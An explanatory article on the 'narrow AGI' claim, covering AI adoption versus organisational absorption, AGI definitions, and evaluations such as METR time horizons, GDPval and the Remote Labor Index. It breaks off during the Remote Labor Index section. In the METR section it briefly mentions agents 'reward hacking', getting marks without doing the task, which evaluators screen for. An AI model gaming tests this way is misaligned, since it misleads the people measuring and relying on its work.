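# Can AI capabilities in a domain outpace organisations' ability to absorb them? The "narrow AGI" argument and its evidence

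## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI coding agents increase the amount of code developers write far more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It found that agents working alongside a developer raised lines written by 741% and releases by 20%.

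One explanation for differences of this kind is the claim that AI reaches the level of a competent professional in one domain before it does so everywhere, and that organisations in that domain cannot change how they work fast enough to use it. A domain is a field of work with its own tasks and standards, such as software engineering or radiology. Some people call AI that has reached this level in one domain "narrow AGI", after artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

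Either part of the claim could be true without the other. AI might match a professional, and firms might put it to good use within months. Or firms might be slow to change but lose nothing by it, because the AI was never good enough to justify the change. From outside, this second case is hard to tell apart from the claim being true, because in both cases AI does well on tests and firms produce about as much as before.

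### What agents can do in late 2026

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In late 2026, agents can complete a clearly specified job on a computer, often faster than a person. They do this best in software. They are less dependable when only an experienced person could tell good work from bad.

OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, can be used to fill in online forms, update customer records, research a question and draft the summary, analyse scientific data, and install and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Latent Space, a newsletter for people who build with AI, tried Astra on every practical task its staff could think of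 and counted it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

AI models do less well on work that cannot be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the tests that METR, a non-profit, runs on AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports some of the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

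### Adoption, absorption and diffusion

Suppose a law firm that reviews shop leases buys licences for an AI agent, and a few junior lawyers start using it to summarise documents. This is adoption, which means starting to use a technology, however lightly. The firm's clients may notice no difference, because a summary that now takes ten minutes instead of three hours still has to wait for the one partner with the authority to sign the advice.

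Absorption means changing how a firm works so that the technology increases its final output. The partners might agree on which clauses a lawyer must still read and which the agent can handle alone. They might ask clients to send documents in a form the agent can search, have someone check a sample every week for mistakes, and stop charging by the hour for reading. If the firm then sends out more leases a month without an increase in errors, it has absorbed the technology. Diffusion is the spread of the technology to other firms and through the economy.

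Adoption is by far the easiest of these to count. In a survey in March, the law firm would have said it used AI, although nothing that mattered to its clients had changed. Wide diffusion can therefore go with a small effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) estimates that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million GitHub contributions. Their estimates describe older tools than the agents of late 2026. The 3.6% also measures output in code contributions, which are far removed from anything a customer uses, so it is not quite a measure of absorption.

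### Three senses of "outpace"

Someone who says that AI is outpacing organisations may mean that organisations lag behind AI capabilities, that the lag is widening, or that AI output is overloading the people who have to deal with it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A lag means that some capability is unused, where capability is what an AI system can do once someone has given it the task, the information and the permission it needs. Showing a lag takes two measurements from the same domain at about the same time: how well the AI does the domain's real work by the domain's own standards, and how much more the organisations that have the AI are producing. The law firm could run the agent on last year's leases, have a partner mark the results without knowing who wrote them, and compare the marks with the increase in the number of leases it completes each month. A lag on its own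 is a modest finding, because any technology that requires people to rearrange their work will produce one. A lag of six months would hardly justify the word "outpace".

To show that the lag is widening, an observer has to repeat both measurements over several years and decide what to count. The earlier autocomplete tools that Demirer and colleagues studied, which suggest code as a developer types, raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents raised them by 741% and 20%. Developers are falling further behind their tools if the measure is the gap between code and releases, but if it is releases alone, they get twice as much out of the newer tools. The lag can also shrink in years while the amount of unused capability grows. This would happen if firms once took ten years to make use of a new capability and now take three, but AI improves more in three years than it used to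 in ten.

Overload occurs when AI output arrives faster than an organisation can check it or act on it. The output often comes from outsiders, so an organisation can be overloaded without having adopted any AI. The law firm would be overloaded if the other side's AI agent sent it four hundred proposed amendments in one night. Evidence of overload would be a growing backlog, slower replies, a rising share of rejected submissions, or more mistakes getting past reviewers.

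AI doesn't need to produce work of professional quality to cause overload. Bad work takes time to reject, sometimes more than good work takes to accept. Overload therefore lends little support to the first half of the claim. Demirer and colleagues cite a finding by Reimers and Waldfogel that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. This increase is overload only if the people who sort and choose books have fallen behind, which a count of titles cannot show.

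### Absorptive capacity and cultural lag

Two law firms can buy the same AI agent and benefit from it to very different degrees. Cohen and Levinthal gave the standard explanation in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They based this partly on research into the psychology of learning, which found that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also drew on evidence from industry that firms that do their own research make better use of research done elsewhere.

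A firm's absorptive capacity is also more than the sum of what its employees can learn, because knowledge has to get from whoever first picks it up to whoever can use it. Many firms rely on a "gatekeeper", who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal thought a single gatekeeper would serve a firm badly when technology was changing fast and nobody could tell where in the firm a new development would matter. In those conditions, they thought a firm should expose many employees to outside developments. On this view, a law firm that makes one partner responsible for AI has probably made a mistake, at least in 2026.

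*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that over 10,000 publications cited the idea in its first twenty years. The idea has two consequences for the claim about AI. First, because learning builds on earlier learning, a firm that starts early should find each later step easier, while a firm that holds back may be unable to absorb AI later. An average across firms will therefore hide a good deal of variation. Second, the firms that know most about AI should absorb it first.

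AI companies do seem to fit the second prediction. METR assessed Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

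It is less clear how well the 1990 theory carries over to an ordinary firm. Cohen and Levinthal were mainly concerned with technical knowledge, which people have to understand before they can use it. People may need less technical understanding to use an agent that takes instructions in plain English. The law firm does not need to know how a language model works, but it does need lawyers who already know leases to find the clauses the agent gets wrong.

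The broader idea that institutions lag behind technology is much older. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that "material culture", meaning machines, factories and goods, usually changes first, and that the customs and laws that govern their use change later, after a delay he called a cultural lag. Laws to compensate injured workers, for instance, came well after the machines that injured them. Ogburn allowed that a society with enough foresight might adapt in advance, but he saw little sign of this and expected lags to pile up as inventions came faster, an early version of the widening lag.

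*Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, describes how critics attacked the idea as subjective and how many intellectuals kept using it anyway. Another of Ogburn's examples illustrates this criticism. By his reckoning, Americans kept felling their forests as if the supply were endless for at least twenty-five years after they should have begun to conserve them. Records can show roughly when conservation began, but when it should have begun is a judgement about what people ought to have seen and done.

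The same difficulty arises with AI. Measuring how far behind a firm is requires a date on which AI became good enough to justify reorganising the firm, and people disagree about that date. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) restates the old worry for AI, warning of risks that arise when "technical capability grows faster than organisational absorption". Herrera offers this as a concept for others to test and does not try to date or measure the lag.

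### Slow organisations or overstated capability

When AI has less measured effect than its test results suggest it should, there are two rival explanations. One is that AI can do the work but organisations are slow to use it, because the information is in the wrong place, the wrong person has to approve the result, or nobody has rewritten the contract. The other is that the tests overstate what AI can do at work, so there is less to absorb than there seems to be.

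*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives good reasons to take the overstatement explanation seriously. Test designers often set difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than by what people can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models towards the test. When Epoch graded AI on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, the best models averaged 65%. An organisation's slowness can hardly explain that score, since Epoch gave the models the work and wanted it done. Still, a model that gets two-thirds of the way might save its user a lot of time.

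A starker comparison uses time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent will complete at a stated success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The gap is harder to explain by slow adoption at these firms, which have strong motives to use AI and many people who know how. The ratios are uncertain, because the benchmark-based figures are extrapolations and METR warns that its own measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. The direction of the difference is easier to believe than its size, because OpenAI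 has reported, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original tasks.

Which of the two explanations fits a failure also depends on how capability is defined, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the explanation. Suppose the agent fails because the current version of a lease is in a colleague's inbox. If capability means what the agent can do once it has the information, the firm is at fault. But a competent junior lawyer would have asked for the lease. Hong and colleagues count gathering context as part of the job, so by their standard the agent has failed.

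A better way to separate the explanations is to keep the AI the same and change the organisation. For example, the law firm could use the same agent but give three more people the authority to sign. If many more finished leases go out, the agent was already capable and the firm was holding back its output. If several sensible reorganisations make no difference, that suggests the agent is the constraint.

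Another test is to keep the organisation the same and change the AI. If a better model raises output when the firm has changed nothing else, the old model was not good enough for the firm as it was organised. The firm may still have been badly organised, because a better model can make up for that. Demirer and colleagues point out that AI that wrote better code would need less human review, so review would delay work less even if nobody reorganised it. If output doesn't rise, the result is even harder to interpret, because the firm may be the obstacle or the new model's higher test scores may reflect skills that this work does not need. Only changing the organisation could show which explanation is right.

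METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that isolates the effect of changing the AI. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, a script for adapting an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The older model had clearly been limiting its users' progress. But the task was self-contained, with no partner to approve the work and no client waiting for it, so the result doesn't show how much a better model would help a whole firm.

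Changing the organisation while keeping the AI the same is harder, partly because new models come out so often. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's October 2026 results, and by November Epoch was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Few firms can redesign how they work in a month, so a firm that wanted to run the experiment properly would have to keep using an outdated model, perhaps for a year, while its competitors upgraded.

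## What people mean by "narrow AGI"

"Narrow AGI" sounds like a contradiction, because AGI became popular as the opposite of "narrow AI". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) traces the term "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 article on military technology for AI that could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised it in the 2000s. According to IBM, Goertzel contrasted AGI in a 2007 book with "narrow AI", which is intelligent only within a particular domain, such as chess or forecasting. He wanted researchers to return to a larger ambition. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), he recalls that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines.

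The term is less contradictory than it looks, because nothing is completely general. Goertzel himself pointed out in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that human intelligence is not fully general and that no real machine's will be either. A property lawyer may be bad at chemistry and still handle almost anything that comes up in a lease, including a clause nobody has seen before or a client who changes her mind. A chess program, by contrast, can handle only chess positions. People who speak of narrow AGI usually seem to mean AI that is flexible within one field of work, as the lawyer is.

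The phrase "narrow AGI" has no standard source, and nobody seems to have defined it in a way that others follow. Most people who have the same idea use their own term for it.

### Labels for AI at a professional's level

The closest match to "narrow AGI" is probably "Code AGI". In *Cognition* (2025), swyx, a software engineer and writer who works on the newsletter Latent Space, predicted that AI would reach Code AGI in 20% of the time that full AGI takes, and that Code AGI would capture 80% of the value. He wrote the essay to announce that he was joining Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin. He took his ratio from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, and offered no calculation to support it. He also didn't explain how anyone would know that Code AGI had arrived.

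Other labels cover more professions. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, spoke of "professional-grade AGI", meaning AI that could do most of the tasks of professionals such as lawyers and accountants. A month earlier Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, had said that AI had already passed AGI in some domains. In 2023 Suleyman had proposed a more exact test for "artificial capable intelligence", which an AI would pass by turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked the test's emphasis on a long real-world task but worried that aiming an AI purely at profit might make it behave dangerously.

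In January 2026, investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay, *2026*. They called agents that can work for long stretches "functionally AGI" and defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Their examples are each specific to one profession, although the definition sounds general. They wrote that one company's agents work as junior lawyers, another's as a medical specialist and another's as a recruiter. Their test is whether you could hire the agent, but they gave no measurements of how these agents compare with people in those jobs.

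*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), by analysts at the research firm Forrester, sets a lower standard. It describes a first stage, "competent AGI", which works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days. A human professional who needed close supervision would probably not be considered competent.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, instead starts with a system that can attempt nearly anything and looks for where it falls short. By April 2025 he was using the term "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025) for AI that was superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where it could help. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), published in November, he counted AI as AGI if it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual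 tasks that people can do on a computer, and judged that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. He acknowledged that this criterion leaves out the physical world and dealings with other people, and therefore a good part of most jobs.

By 2026, the failures Mollick found were mostly failures of taste rather than simple errors. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own. An AI like this could count as a narrow AGI in a domain where taste hardly matters. In other domains, someone has to spot the problems as Mollick did, and that person's time is easy to overlook.

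### The *Levels of AGI* grid

The best-known attempt to put such claims on a common scale is a grid that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023 and revised in September 2025. They rate an AI system separately on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
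|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
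| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes | Not yet achieved |

The percentiles compare AI only with people who have the skill in question, so an agent that reviews leases is compared with lawyers, not the public. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI" and says that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

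An AI that could do most of a software engineer's job would clearly be at Level 2 or above, but it doesn't fit well in either the narrow or the general column. The narrow column is for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". Engineers also have to work out what a vague request means, learn their way around an unfamiliar program and know when to ask a colleague. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as requirements for generality. A professional-level AI software engineer is probably "Competent Narrow AI" on a literal reading of the grid, the same category as Siri, although it would need several of the abilities that define the general column.

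Other researchers have proposed categories between the grid's narrow and general columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a category called "specialized generalist intelligence" between narrow and general AI. It gives two medical systems, MedPrompt and MedGemini, as early examples and marks the later stages as not yet achieved. This category is very close to what people mean by narrow AGI, though its name has not caught on.

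The DeepMind group returned to the problem in January 2026 with *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a level of AGI as a floor with spikes of greater ability above it. In these terms, a narrow AGI is a system with a spike at professional level in one domain. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that such a system could replace labour in some sectors before AI reaches the higher levels of AGI, provided that its floor is high enough, perhaps at "Competent". If the floor is low, they expect even high spikes to have little effect, because a brilliant mathematician with no memory or ability to plan is not much use. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it. If they are right, AI cannot become a professional in one domain while staying poor at everything else, and the first half of the narrow AGI claim is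 true only in a mild form.

The original grid is also relevant to whether organisations are slow or AI is overrated. Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. They criticised OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", partly because economic value depends on deployment, which legal or social obstacles can block. Under that definition, slow organisations could make AI look less advanced than it is. The grid avoids this problem, but an agent that fails to ask for a missing lease still rates lower on the grid.

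### Why some domains may get there first

Developers can train a model most cheaply on work that a computer can mark. To train a model to write code, they have it produce many versions of a program, run automatic tests on each, and adjust the model to make answers like those that passed more likely. In mathematics, proof-checking software can do the marking. Nobody has to read the answers, so developers can repeat the cycle as often as their computers allow. Advice on a lease is much harder to mark. A law firm partner has to read it, two partners may disagree about it, and the worst mistakes may be discovered only when the tenant moves out years later.

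swyx treats this as something everybody already knows about code and adds a second reason for its lead. People who build coding agents use them all day, so they notice what is wrong with them and can use each version to help build the next.

However, this reasoning applies better to tasks than to whole domains. Automatic tests can show that a program does what the tests require, but not that customers wanted it. A computer can also easily check some legal work, for example by confirming that every cross-reference in a lease points to a clause that exists. So checkability is a good reason to expect AI to excel at parts of software engineering, but a weaker reason to expect it to master the whole job before it masters law.

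Morris and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that training on checkable rewards may make models more jagged, and they propose a way to test this. For each task, their method subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ. The result shows how far the model is above or below the human average, in the same units for every task. They cap it at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The standard deviation of these results across tasks is the model's "jaggedness index". A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything, relative to people, scores zero.

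As an illustration, they calculated the index for two of Google's models using two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 and 0.47 above average, and its index fell to 0.91 because it had improved at both but more at the puzzles. Two tests are far too few to show a trend. The visual puzzles also have exact answers that a computer can mark, so the example can't show whether models are falling behind on work that can't be checked.

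In reply to the argument from checkability, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a model that gets better at work a computer can mark also gets better at work a computer can't. If he is right, one domain may not stay ahead of the others for long. Two findings fit his reply but don't prove it. METR's staff saw AI-written designs for new tests improve within a year, and nobody can mark such designs automatically. Mollick, who assesses business plans for a living, asked Fable to start a business and said he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced its plan at the end of a semester. But developers also train models on human judgements, so the improvement may not have come from training on code and mathematics. METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, which suggests that if skill does carry over, it does so late.

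### Why some researchers insist on generality

The label "narrow AGI" drops generality, which may be the reason people cared about AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence based on the results of mental tests. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of a total score, and 100% is AGI.

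GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. In August 2026 the project's website showed no scores for later models, so the 43-point gap between GPT-5's score and 100% describes AI that is now more than a year old. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that GPT-5 was close to human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in memory, speed, vision and hearing.

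Equal weights make sense for measuring breadth, but they make the score a poor guide to any one job. An AI that could not hear at all would lose ten points, as would one that could not store new memories. The first might still be an excellent programmer, but the second would have to relearn its employer's systems every day. Even an AI with a perfect score might not be able to do a specialised job such as law, because the score's standard is a well-educated adult, who is not usually a competent lawyer.

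Todd gives an economic reason to reserve the term "AGI" for general systems. He argues that an AI with a narrower range of abilities than a person remains a tool that makes its users more productive. An AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce and might speed up growth enormously. He worries that people who hear that AGI is already here, and see nothing dramatic happening, will conclude that AGI doesn't matter much. People could make the same mistake about narrow AGI. If an AI can do most of an engineer's work but a person still has to do the rest, its effects may look like those of a very good tool, and the lack of dramatic economic growth would not show that firms were slow to adopt it.

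General tests do little to settle whether a system is AGI, either. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Neither defined the term. In response, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had yet tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

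Where Astra had results, they depended heavily on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The society also pointed out that one system's achievements should not be credited to another. When OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, the proof came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to verify it. A law firm has a similar reason for caution, because it can absorb only the AI it can buy.

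### Sales pitches and testable thresholds

Many of the people who promote these labels have something to sell. swyx introduced Code AGI while explaining why he was joining Cognition, which makes coding agents. Turing Post credits his thesis with recasting Cognition's agent, Devin, as far more than "a product demo". Investors valued the company at $10.2 billion in 2025 and at $48 billion by September 2026. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, has said that AGI has arrived, but admitted in Every's *How Cognition Built the World’s First Coding Agent Before Claude Code* that he was being "a little bit facetious". The Sequoia essay says openly that its authors are investors with no authority to propose a technical definition. Forrester's analysts thought Huang's announcement sounded like marketing, although they too put the arrival of AGI in their headline.

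A commercial interest in these claims doesn't make them false. Cognition reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, and its customers presumably get some value from its product. But that interest helps explain why so few of the labels come with a condition that an AI could fail. People can keep calling an AI "functionally AGI" after almost any test result, because they decide what counts as figuring things out.

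The best defence of a domain threshold is that it can be much easier to test than a general one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping AGI as a goalpost and watching specific capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or doing AI research without human help, because these give clearer measures. Hendrycks co-wrote it a few months before he and his colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, so even a leading advocate of measuring breadth sees the use of narrower thresholds. Todd also prefers precise milestones where possible. He cites a demanding but clear one from the forecasting group AI Futures, the "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the whole software engineering staff of a leading AI project.

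Uneven progress strengthens this defence. The post *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who argues that jagged progress could put long gaps between the dates on which different definitions of AGI are met. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, every definition might have been met at about the same time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly conceded that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on even the year in which AGI arrived. Two lawyers could more easily agree on whether an agent had reviewed last year's leases properly.

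### A working definition

Narrow AGI is AI that can do most of the work of a competent professional in one domain but not in every domain. Testing whether an AI meets this description requires measuring how much of the work it covers, how reliably it does that work, how much supervision it needs and what it costs.

Coverage is the share of the domain's work that the AI can do at all. Counting tasks can be misleading, because the count depends on who wrote the list. Morris and colleagues note that one American catalogue divides work into 232 activities, while a European one lists about 14,000 skills. The share of professionals' hours that the tasks take up is a better measure. The law firm would have to count the hours spent on phone calls with clients and arguments with the other side, even though an agent that reads documents can attempt neither.

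Reliability is the share of attempts that meet the domain's ordinary standard. The blind marking should include professionals' work, since lawyers make mistakes too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how well various definitions could settle disputes about AGI, points out that the percentiles in the *Levels of AGI* grid need further specification before anyone can apply them. "Better than half of lawyers" means little until someone specifies which lawyers, which leases and how much time they have. An average can also hide the most serious errors, because one missed break clause (a clause that lets a tenant leave early) may do more harm than fifty clumsy sentences.

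Supervision is the time people spend instructing the AI, checking its work and stepping in when it fails. It is compared with the supervision a human professional in the same job would need, because even good junior lawyers ask questions. Mollick told Fable that its business should take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, and he stopped the experiment before the launch. He suspected that a serious attempt would need a few hours of human work a week, all of which would count as supervision.

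Cost has to include that supervision and the repair of failures. Suppose the agent costs $10 a lease, and a lawyer at $200 an hour takes one hour to check each result and three hours ($600) to do a lease from scratch. If the agent succeeds on 80% of leases and a lawyer redoes the rest, the average cost is $10 + $200 + (20% × $600), or $330. Nearly all of that is the lawyer's time, so halving the price of the AI would save only $5, while halving the checking time would save $100. The agent would break even at a success rate of only 35%, if the check caught every failure. At 40%, the firm would save $30 a lease even though the agent got most leases wrong, so low cost alone is not evidence of professional ability.

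## How AI is tested on professional work

The 80% success rate in the lease example was hypothetical. To measure a real one, someone has to choose the tasks, what the AI may see and use, and who marks the results. Two carefully made tests can give the same model very different scores because these choices differ.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how difficult a task is by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt its tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then averages the times of the successful attempts.

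An AI agent tries each task six times, and software marks the results. Staff also look for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets the marks without doing the task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs for the task. The chance is high for short tasks and falls as they get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

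The curve has a simple formula. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon, then

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so *k* is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 had about a 36% chance at a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon was roughly half a minute.

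METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, too uncertain to take literally, but it shows how much shorter the horizon becomes when an employer wants near-certainty.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore often have been useless, but it would have helped a lot to know in advance which tasks GPT-5 could do.

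The people METR compares with AI agents know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who had worked on the same program for years would probably finish sooner. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

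METR has found that horizons also grow exponentially in other domains, but from different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This supports the idea that AI reaches a professional's level in some domains well before others, although AI can have a long horizon in a domain without reaching that level.

METR's main difficulty in 2026 has been finding tasks that are hard enough. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that could challenge the newest models. In May, it added the warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day as its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026) ran a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

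METR has since added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, horizons doubled every four months in the original measurements, a rate that would multiply them by eight in a year. An older summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, put the doubling time at about seven months. But models have progressed less on the new open-ended tasks than on the checkable ones. For instance, they did worse than people when METR had them grade philosophical arguments.

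### Blind comparison in GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether experts think an AI's finished work is as good as a professional's. OpenAI recruited experienced people in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work and complete each one. The AI gets the same request and files. Another expert in the occupation then compares the two results without knowing which is the AI's, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

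In one task that Epoch AI describes, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer. The AI gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, finds the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

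When GDPval launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its own GPT-5.2. Models from late 2026 are far better than both, so they probably have little room left to improve on GDPval.

Blind comparison is a good way to judge quality because an expert can notice a clumsy layout or a misjudged tone that an automatic test would miss. It also compares AI with real human work, mistakes included. But a tie counts as a success, so two equally good professionals would each score more than 50%. A score of 71% also doesn't measure how far the agent fell short in the other 29%. A law firm would want to know whether it lost because of dull prose or because it missed a break clause.

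### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, with longer projects and much lower scores. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They gathered 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. Scale AI reports that the projects took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours, and that the median price was $200.

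An agent receives the client's original brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated only if they find the AI's work at least as good, judging by what a paying client would accept. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

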